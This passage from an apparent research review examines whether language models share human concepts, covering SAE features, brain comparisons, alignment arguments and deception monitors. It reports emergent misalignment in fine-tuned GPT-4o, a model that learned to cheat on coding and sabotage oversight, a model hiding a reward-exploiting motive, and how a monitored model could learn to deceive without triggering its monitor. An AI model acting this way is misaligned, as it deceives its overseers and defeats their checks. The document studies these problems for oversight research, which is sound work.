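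All 40 or more models produced clusters that matched the human categories better than chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the models averaged about 0.45 at the input layer and 0.55 at the best layer. This is a harder test than sorting objects into categories supplied in advance, because k-means has to find the categories. But BERT, a much older and smaller model, reached 0.60, and simple word vectors did about as well as recent models. As with the locations of cities, much of the agreement seems to come from which words appear together in text.

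Agreement within categories was weaker. People consider robins more typical birds than penguins, so Shani and colleagues checked whether "robin" was also closer to "bird" in the models' activations. For most models, the rank correlation with human typicality was below 0.2. However, a single similarity score between two words is a crude measure of typicality. Xu and colleagues obtained much higher correlations for other graded properties by measuring position along a particular direction.

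The claim about compression rests on a score L, for which lower is better:

L = I(X; C) + β · (1/n) Σᵢ ‖eᵢ − ēᵢ‖²

The first term is complexity, the number of bits that an item's category C provides about which item X it is. Small, precise categories provide more bits and so raise complexity. The second term is distortion, which is low when the embeddings of a category's members lie close together. In this term, eᵢ is the embedding of item i, ēᵢ is the average embedding of its category, and n is the number of items. The constant β, which the researchers set to 1, sets the weight of distortion.

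The models' clusters scored better than the human categories at every number of clusters tested. Shani and colleagues infer that models favour statistical efficiency, while people keep less efficient concepts that preserve detail.

However, the test heavily favours the models. Suppose a model places six animals on a line, with the robin at 0, the eagle at 1, the bat at 2, the penguin at 7, the dolphin at 8 and the seal at 9. Sorting them into birds and mammals gives two groups of three. K-means also gives two groups of three, but puts the robin, eagle and bat together. Both groupings have a complexity of 1 bit, but the distortion is 9.56 for birds and mammals and 0.67 for the k-means groups, so L is 10.56 for the human categories and 1.67 for the model's.

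This happens because k-means is designed to minimise distortion in the model's own space, so human categories would be very unlikely to score better there, even if they summarised the animals very well. If the distances came from human similarity judgements instead, the human categories would probably score better. Comparing both sets of groups in both spaces would be fairer. Shani and colleagues also found no relationship between a model's L and its score on a broad test of knowledge, which is another reason to give the difference little weight.

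### Individual features and human ratings

Chlapanis and colleagues looked for human dimensions inside two Gemma 3 models by comparing the models' SAE features with human ratings. They first selected features using sentences written to end in one of 426 nouns, with the noun removed, keeping those that were regularly active just before at least five nouns of the same kind, such as social nouns. They then gave the models prompts asking for properties of the nouns that people had rated, and compared each feature's strength with the ratings.

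For most dimensions, the best feature had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8 with the human ratings. Choosing the best of many features inflates these correlations, but chance alone can't explain them, because even the best of 10,000 unrelated features would typically have a correlation of only about 0.14 across 751 words.

A feature can track a human dimension without representing it, however. These are examples of features that are available in a public browser, with descriptions that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote from their activations (the best features overall were mostly not available there):

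| Dimension people rated | Correlation | Description of the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Internal states | 0.647 | Emotional and motivational states |
| Senses | 0.575 | Edible foods and taste |
| Self-motion | 0.426 | Forceful or momentous events |
| Social content | 0.375 | Family and kinship |
| Time | 0.373 | Advantages and setbacks |

The feature for internal states is a plausible match. The one for social content is much narrower than the human dimension, and the one for time seems to concern something else. People can recognise all these topics, which gives some support for human-compatibility, but few of them match the dimensions that people rated. Psychologists chose those dimensions, so a poor match isn't strong evidence against human-compatibility.

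In a further test, the researchers strengthened the best-matching feature for each dimension, and Gemma listed more properties of the corresponding kind. Social properties increased by 14.7%, but strengthening the magnitude feature, which the researchers expected to increase associations, raised them by only 1.7%. The researchers treat this test as a check on the features, because forcing a feature to an unusually high strength does not show how the model normally uses it.

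### Features and brain activity

Researchers can use brain scans instead of asking people for ratings on dimensions chosen in advance. They record brain activity while people listen to sentences, run the same sentences through a language model, and fit a regression that predicts the activity from the model's features. The regression makes a separate prediction for each voxel, a small volume of brain tissue containing hundreds of thousands of neurons.

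Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, used brain recordings of eight people listening to stories. GPT-4 sorted the SAE features of GPT-2 XL into types such as grammar and meaning. The meaning features alone predicted brain activity with a correlation of 0.285, compared with 0.304 for all features and 0.198 for an equal number of random features.

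Good predictions are weak evidence that the features match anything in the brain. The regression can combine thousands of features in any proportions, so it mostly tests what information is present. Activations rebuilt from the SAE predicted brain activity about as well as the original activations, and principal components did only somewhat worse than the features for meaning, with a correlation of 0.251.

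A comparison of brain regions is more informative. Before looking at their results, Guo and colleagues used earlier brain research to predict which of five regions would respond to each of five kinds of meaning, such as emotions or places. They marked 10 of the 25 combinations as likely. Seven combinations were statistically significant, and six of those were among the 10, compared with about three expected by chance. Ordinary human ratings of words matched the predicted pattern less well, but the researchers used only four ratings, compared with thousands of SAE features.

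*Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (Lepori, Kay and Tuckute, 2026) provides better evidence about individual features, because its regression had to choose a small number of them. Eight people heard 200 sentences in a high-resolution scanner. The regression predicted their brain activity from the features of a Matryoshka SAE of Gemma 2 2B, which learns its features in nested sets, starting with a small set that can roughly reconstruct the activations on its own. With an average of 18 features per voxel, the regression predicted brain activity about as well as the full activations did.

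Some features helped predict brain activity in every participant. A feature for scenery predicted lower activity in 156 of 160 voxels that respond to abstract sentences, and one for emotions and relationships predicted higher activity in 144. The regressions also relied disproportionately on the first 128 features, which are the most general and make up 0.4% of the dictionary. We would expect this if people and models share a fairly small set of broad summaries. But a voxel averages over so many neurons that it might not register finer concepts even if the brain has them.

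Some features that predict brain activity aren't concepts. One of the two that Lepori and colleagues found most often in the brain's language regions tracks how many tokens a sentence contains. All the sentences had the same number of words, so the feature was probably picking up rare words, which the model splits into more tokens. It would be a mistake to count such a feature as a concept shared by people and models.

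### What a feature's label shows

Feature descriptions are the most common evidence that models have human concepts. Language models write nearly all of these descriptions and score them by using each one to predict where its feature is active. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), describing and scoring 540 features this way cost about $50. Checking descriptions by hand is impractical for dictionaries with tens or hundreds of thousands of features, and *DECODE* (2026) warns that the automatic descriptions are often unfaithful.

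*SAEExplainer* (2026) reports a feature that had been described as "third-person singular verbs" but responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. Because "Hates" is a third-person singular verb, every passage that activated the feature also fitted the wrong description. The mistake showed only when new sentences with other verbs, such as "she walks", did not activate the feature.

Human-compatibility requires a feature to have the same boundaries as a person's concept, but a readable label shows only that a person can describe the examples that activate the feature. The label can be too broad, as it was here, or it can fit only the strongest examples. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports a feature that was described as phrases about weight loss, although its highest recorded activation occurs only on the marker that begins every text.

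*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a more demanding test. Its descriptions draw on weak as well as strong activations, and the scoring includes near misses, which are passages where the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar direction is active. Even a description that passes may reveal little about the feature's effect on the model's output. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) points out that a label based on the strongest examples can describe the contexts where a feature is active without describing that effect. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) treats its own labels as "brief interpretability anchors" for a similar reason.

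Comparing a feature with human judgements of borderline cases would test the boundaries better. The data that Shani and colleagues released include ratings of how certain people are that an item belongs to a category. For example, people are sure that a dress is clothing but less sure about a plaster. Researchers could measure how strongly a feature labelled "clothing" activates on each item and check whether it activates less on the items people are unsure about. They would need to repeat this with several dictionaries, because feature absorption can leave gaps in a feature (such as "clothing, except shirts") even if the model's own concept has none.

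## Specifying and overseeing AI goals in human terms

The match between a model's concepts and human ones matters most for the concepts people would use to state an AI system's goals or check its behaviour. A feature labelled "clothing" that misses shirts does little harm, but an overseer who relies on a feature labelled "deception" that misses some lies could approve a system that deceives people. Natural abstractions could make goals easier to state and behaviour easier to check, and the arguments for this rely on different parts of the hypothesis.

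### From shared concepts to aligned goals

In *Alignment By Default*, a post from 2020, Wentworth asks whether ordinary AI development could produce systems that pursue human values without special effort. A simulation of every molecule in a forest and its visitors would contain everything there is to know about the trees and about the visitors' values, but finding either among the molecules would be very hard. Yet neural networks trained for prediction often represent trees with a single neuron or direction. Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, and he expects human values to get a simple representation for similar reasons. His argument is roughly this:

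1. A system trained to predict the world ends up with a simple representation of human values.
2. When people then train the system on data about what they want, using this representation is an easy way to score well.
3. The data are accurate enough to favour human values, but too noisy for the system to learn the flaws in how people collected them.
4. Therefore, the system ends up pursuing human values, although nobody had to define or locate them.

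The third premise requires a delicate balance between the evidence in the ratings and the complexity of modelling the raters. Suppose people rate pairs of answers, and in 2% of cases they prefer a flattering falsehood to the truth. The system could aim at what people value, which includes honesty, or at whatever raters approve of. If random errors flip 20% of the ratings, each case where the two aims differ favours the second aim by (1 − 2 × 0.2) × log₂(0.8/0.2), or 1.2 bits on average. A thousand ratings contain about 20 such cases, or 24 bits of evidence for the wrong aim. An idealised learner that already represents human values might still aim at them if modelling the raters would add more than 24 bits of complexity. With 100,000 ratings, the evidence grows to 2,400 bits, and the learner would probably adopt the wrong aim. Wentworth accepts that the right balance may not exist.

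He gives the first premise a probability of about 70%, and the rest of the path 10 to 20% if the first premise is true. Multiplying these gives 7 to 14%, consistent with his overall estimate of about 10% in the short term. He roughly halves that estimate for the long term. He most expects the path to fail because developers keep whichever systems seem to behave well, and so select for systems that look aligned.

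Wentworth's 2022 post *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* proposes a more deliberate route:

1. The system has an internal concept of something worth aiming at, such as human values, what the user intends, or corrigibility (a willingness to accept correction).
2. It chooses actions with a general-purpose search, a process that takes a goal and looks for ways to achieve it.
3. Interpretability tools can find both the concept and the search.
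4. Therefore, developers can make the concept the goal of the search.

This would prevent the system from learning a different goal from the one its developers intended. They would still have to choose the right goal, and Wentworth doesn't think the method is robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong goal could be disastrous. He also expects developers to have to write the goal in the system's own concepts instead of finding it ready-made. He guesses that "user intention" would be easier to express this way than "human values".

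One critic in the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* doubts the second premise. The critic argues that a system that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. If it compares only ten, or a million, most of its skill would lie in coming up with those plans, and giving the search a new goal might not redirect that skill. Wentworth replies that people can apply themselves to almost any task they are given, and that developers would need to replace only the outermost goal, since the search sets its own subgoals. Another commenter notes that the chess engine Stockfish relies on shortcuts for judging who is likely to win, which would be of little use if the goal were to have as many pawns as possible.

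The critic also notes that the plan fails without very good tools, while some other proposals benefit from even weak ones. In a debate between two AI systems, for example, a limited tool might let one show that the other is thinking about pathogens. The natural abstraction hypothesis doesn't cover whether systems contain a general-purpose search, so comparing features between models can't settle this dispute.

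Both of Wentworth's routes face the problem of ontology identification, which is finding what a concept in one picture of the world corresponds to in another. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem on natural latents implies that a translation exists if people and the system make the same predictions about the same parts of the world, the system's variables account for everything those parts have in common, and the human concept is a natural latent of those parts. People might still be unable to find or compute it. The human concept can also stop being a natural latent when a system knows more than people do. For most of history, a beating heart and a working brain went together, and "alive" summarised both. With a ventilator, a heart can keep beating after the brain has permanently stopped working, so the instruction "keep the patient alive" is ambiguous for such a patient. A system with a much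 more detailed picture of the world might find that many human concepts combine things that can occur separately. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* warns that even if a weak form of the hypothesis is true, an AI system's concepts of the things people care about could be very fuzzy.

The three arguments make different demands on the hypothesis:

| Argument | Abstractability | Convergence | Human-compatibility | What else it needs |
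|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment by default | Needed | Needed for systems trained to predict | Needed for human values | Feedback that favours values over raters' approval |
| Retargeting the search | Helpful, since a compact concept is easier to find | Not needed if the one system has the concept | Needed for the chosen goal | A general-purpose search, and tools that can find it |
| Translating between ontologies | Needed | Needed between people and the system | Needed for each concept to translate | An encoding that people can read |

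All three arguments depend on human-compatibility, for which the experimental evidence is fairly weak. Convergence between models matters less to the second argument, but it would give developers a reason to expect the concept in a model before they look for it, and might let them reuse their tools across models.

### Human values and the things people care about

The first premise of alignment by default refers to human values, but Wentworth later commented that his 70% was the probability that the hypothesis is true and that the inputs to human values, the things people care about, are natural abstractions. By then he had raised this probability to at least 85%, but he was less certain that human values themselves are a natural abstraction.

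Liberty is one input to people's values. Two people can agree about what liberty is and still disagree about how much of it to give up for safety, and that trade-off is part of their values. Wentworth said the main argument against values being natural is that they can differ widely between cultures. If two groups have much the same concepts of family, property and freedom but weigh them differently, a system can't work out the correct weights just by learning the concepts.

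Most experiments on language models, such as probes for cities and comparisons of everyday objects, test at best whether a model represents things people might care about, not how it would trade them off. Even some of these concepts are in doubt, since the models tested by Chlapanis and colleagues matched people poorly on abstract words. Models that share only human concepts, and not human values, may still be enough for a good deal of oversight. An instruction such as "do not switch off the monitoring software" uses only concepts of things and events. But following "run this hospital well" takes something closer to human values, because it requires weighing patients' comfort, staff workloads and cost.

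A system can also have a concept without having it as a goal. A con artist needs to understand honesty at least as well as an honest person does, and any system that predicts people well will need the concept too. If honesty is a natural abstraction, a system trained to be honest is less likely to learn a crude approximation of it. But it might still understand exactly what its developers want and only act as though it shared their goal.

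### Persona features in GPT-4o

Researchers can study this gap between having a concept and acting on it through emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned (trained further) on a narrow kind of bad behaviour also behaves badly on unrelated topics. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025; not the group that compared Pythia with Mamba) trained copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code or of wrong advice in one of eight areas, such as health or car maintenance. When a user needed money quickly, the copy trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank.

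To find the features responsible, Wang and colleagues used an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on GPT-4o's middle-layer activations on ordinary text. They gave the models 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning and selected 1,000 features by how much their average strength had risen. They then added each feature's decoder direction to the activations of the original GPT-4o. They focused on the ten features that produced the most misalignment while keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less. Subtracting these directions from the misaligned models' activations made the models behave better.

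The feature with the largest effect, which the researchers call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotes from morally questionable characters and to prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards by asking it to play a character. Several of the others respond to sarcasm, including long passages of sarcastic bad advice. GPT-4o thus seems to have had a concept of a villain before the fine-tuning, which apparently made it start acting on that concept. This was easy to reverse, as fewer than 200 examples of correct code almost eliminated the misalignment in a model trained on insecure code.

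The change in the toxic persona feature's strength perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. This is partly because the researchers selected the feature by ranking features using nine of the misaligned models. However, those nine were trained on insecure code or obviously wrong advice, and the change also distinguished the models trained on subtly wrong advice, which weren't used in the ranking.

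The feature may also work as an early warning. When the researchers mixed correct and incorrect examples, misalignment appeared on the test prompts once 75% of the code or 25% of the health advice was bad. The toxic persona feature became substantially more active at 5% in both cases. It was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored 0% on the main test of misalignment, but other tests showed it had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. So the feature seems to detect something broader than the behaviour the researchers used to find it.

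No single feature corresponds to "misalignment". Strengthening the toxic persona feature led GPT-4o to recommend more illegal acts but not to make more factual errors, while strengthening a satire feature did increase factual errors. People can recognise both features, which gives some support for human-compatibility, but an overseer who looked only for one feature matching the word "misaligned" could miss a lot of misaligned behaviour.

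Wang and colleagues point out that this was a relatively easy case. They already knew what the bad behaviour was, they could reproduce it with a few prompts, and the models had changed during only a short period of training. When they looked only at the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 features that increased the most, but someone would then have had to recognise from the descriptions that they were important.

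One dictionary worked for every copy of GPT-4o in the study, which is useful for oversight but is weak evidence of convergence. The copies all started from the same weights, so their features should point in nearly the same directions. Wang and colleagues also cite *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (Soligo and colleagues, 2025) among the evidence that a few directions in activation space can describe a broad change in behaviour. That claim concerns how compactly a model represents the change, and another model could represent it just as compactly in different directions.

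*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence across models. It compared four open-weight models before and after misalignment training and found that the training strengthened features related to jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Strengthening individual features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and steering misaligned models brought their rates of misaligned answers almost back to the original levels. Finding features with similar descriptions in several models suggests that the models share some concepts, but it doesn't show that a direction from one model would work in another.

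Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for the likely origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Models trained on similar fiction would be expected to learn similar concepts of a villain, so the fact that they share these features is only weak evidence for a natural abstraction. This may not matter to an overseer, as long as future models are also trained on human stories.

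### Steering with features

Wang and colleagues searched for a suitable steering strength for each feature. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* tests how much such choices matter by using public SAEs for Llama 3.1 to try to reproduce Anthropic's steering results. In one of Anthropic's demonstrations, researchers held a feature for transit infrastructure at five times its maximum strength. When asked the best way to get to a nearby grocery store, Claude 3 Sonnet then said to walk across the bridge instead of just to walk.

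The basic method also worked on Llama. But its effects depended heavily on the layer, the steering strength and the context, and features on similar themes were hard to tell apart. The paper concludes that steering is not yet reliable enough for safety-critical uses.

The effect of steering with a feature can depend on the layer and strength used. This makes it harder to check labels as well as to control models, since researchers often test a feature's label by steering with it. If a supposed deception feature doesn't make the model more deceptive, the label may be wrong, or the researchers may have chosen the wrong layer or strength. If it does, they may have tried several settings until one worked. Using a fixed procedure, with random directions as a control, would make the result easier to interpret.

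The paper recommends that research shift from interpreting a model's internal representations to reliably predicting and controlling its output. That recommendation seems too strong for a test of one model with public SAEs, especially since the GPT-4o features gave an early warning that the output did not. The researchers also assume a weak form of feature universality when they treat results from Llama as evidence about Claude. That evidence would be weaker if the two models turned out to have very different features.

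On current evidence, steering can show that a feature influences a broad theme or style. It is much less reliable for separating closely related concepts, such as lying and writing a story about a liar, or for producing a change of a chosen size.

### Describing activations in words

Instead of labelling a fixed list of features, researchers can train a language model to describe a whole activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method for this at Anthropic. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation h and writes a description of it. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average of

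‖h − R(V(h))‖²

where V is the verbalizer and R is the reconstructor.

This formula does not require the description to make sense to a person, so training could in principle produce a code that only the two parts can use. To discourage this, the researchers first train both parts on summaries written by another model, which brings the explained variance to about 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Paraphrasing a description, reordering its points or translating it into French lowers the score only slightly, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

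This is moderately good evidence that human language can express much of what these activations contain. But the reconstructor is a copy of the same model, so a description that resembles the original passage could lead it to compute a similar activation, and the descriptions do sometimes quote the passage. A high score therefore doesn't show that the model divides the world into human concepts.

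Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to check whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspects it is being tested. They described the activations at 50 random tokens in each conversation and flagged the conversation if any description mentioned an evaluation. They flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both of which were about designing evaluations. In 10 of 16 evaluations, they flagged more than 5% of conversations, and in seven of those ten the model never said it suspected a test. Making the test prompts more realistic lowered the share of conversations flagged or left it the same.

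These results are good evidence that the descriptions track something related to suspicion of a test, but they don't give the probability that the model holds such a belief. A conversation is flagged if the description of any one of its 50 tokens mentions suspicion, so an error rate of 0.1% per token would wrongly flag about 5% of conversations (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). The method can also miss clear cases. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the model's written reasoning showed suspicion in more conversations than the NLA flagged, probably because the 50 tokens seldom fell in the relevant passage.

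In another experiment, AI agents investigated a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that had learned to exploit known flaws in the system scoring its answers, and to conceal this. Agents with an NLA could discover this hidden motive without seeing the training data. Adding an SAE trained on generic text did not reliably help. The SAE had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. A fixed dictionary may therefore lack a rare concept that an overseer needs.

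The NLA started as a copy of the model under investigation, so it may already have contained information about the flaws, an advantage it wouldn't have on an unrelated model. The choice of layer also mattered. When an NLA was trained on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, its descriptions mentioned many of the individual habits but not the underlying idea.

NLAs also often invent details about the text, and further training doesn't reduce this much. For example, one named a specific Korean chronicle when the passage was only about Korean historical records in general. Broad themes are more often correct, as are claims that recur over several tokens, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend trusting those more. They tested this only on claims about the text, which they could check. Claims about a model's intentions might be less accurate.

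Another limitation is the compute needed to generate the descriptions. Each is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token is impractical for conversations of more than about 10,000 tokens, whereas an SAE or a probe needs only a simple calculation per token.

If one NLA could describe several models, it would at least take less training. The researchers report good transfer between fine-tuned versions of the same model, but didn't study it carefully. An informal experiment tested transfer between different model families, using a linear map to translate the directions of 45 SAE features from Qwen2.5-7B into the space of Gemma-3-27B. Gemma's verbalizer then described them. Its descriptions were more similar to the ones Qwen's verbalizer gave for the same features than to those for other features. On average, the cosine similarity between the texts was 0.16 higher for matching features,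 or 0.21 higher after mixing in a typical Gemma activation.

That is encouraging, but the features covered topics as different as war, music and cooking, so getting the general subject right would alone produce an advantage. A feature for food and recipes also became one for preparing mushrooms. An equally large shift could turn a feature for deception into one for crime fiction.

### Moving a deception monitor to a second model

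Suppose developers find a feature in model A that seems to detect deception, and want to use it to monitor model B. Several things have to be true for this to work:

1. **The feature is reproducible in A.** Many GPT-2 features reappeared in nearly every new run, so this is plausible, and the developers can check it by retraining the SAE.

2. **It responds to A deceiving someone, and not just to the topic.** This is doubtful for many features. GPT-4o's toxic persona feature is also active on quotes from fictional characters. In an example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Opus 4.6 had to report the result of a calculation by a tool that gave 492 when the right answer was 491. It reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA mentioned deception only at the answer itself, which the researchers took to mean that the model had noticed the mismatch, rather than planned to deceive.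 A monitor would need to distinguish these cases.

3. **B has the same concept.** The deception-related features that Vetter and colleagues found make this fairly likely for language models trained on similar text. But the features that other researchers found in only one model often concerned how it responds to a topic, so B might divide up dishonest behaviour differently.

4. **The developers can translate the feature into B's space.** SharedSAE and simple linear maps both did this fairly well for many features. Neither result guarantees success for a rare feature, and the mushroom example shows how a translation can change a feature's meaning.

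5. **The threshold for raising an alarm also works in B.** Gemma seemed to share most of its features with other models but at different strengths, so the developers would probably need some labelled examples from B to set a new threshold.

6. **B relies on the concept when it deceives.** The evidence here is mixed, since the same SharedSAE feature often promoted different words in different models. Steering B with the feature would be a useful check, but a failure could be due to the choice of strength or layer.

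7. **The feature keeps working as B changes.** Fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o still used the toxic persona feature, which is good evidence for short periods of training. Wang and colleagues expect that longer training may require other tools, such as crosscoders. If developers also penalise B whenever the monitor raises an alarm, B might learn to deceive people without activating the feature.

Even a monitor that meets all these conditions could be hard to use when deception is rare. Suppose it catches 95% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. If 100 out of a million answers are deceptive, it catches 95 of them and flags about 10,000 honest ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct. It could still be useful for choosing which answers to examine, or for comparing two versions of a model.

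If the developers have plenty of labelled examples from B, they could train an ordinary probe on its activations instead of translating a feature. SAE features brought no consistent improvement over ordinary probes in earlier tests. Translation is more attractive when examples are scarce, which is likely for deception because people often can't tell when a capable model is deceiving them. To test whether translation is worthwhile, researchers could train model B to conceal a known motive, then compare the translated feature with a probe trained on only a handful of B's answers. The test should include honest conversations about lying, since a monitor that detects only the topic would flag those too.
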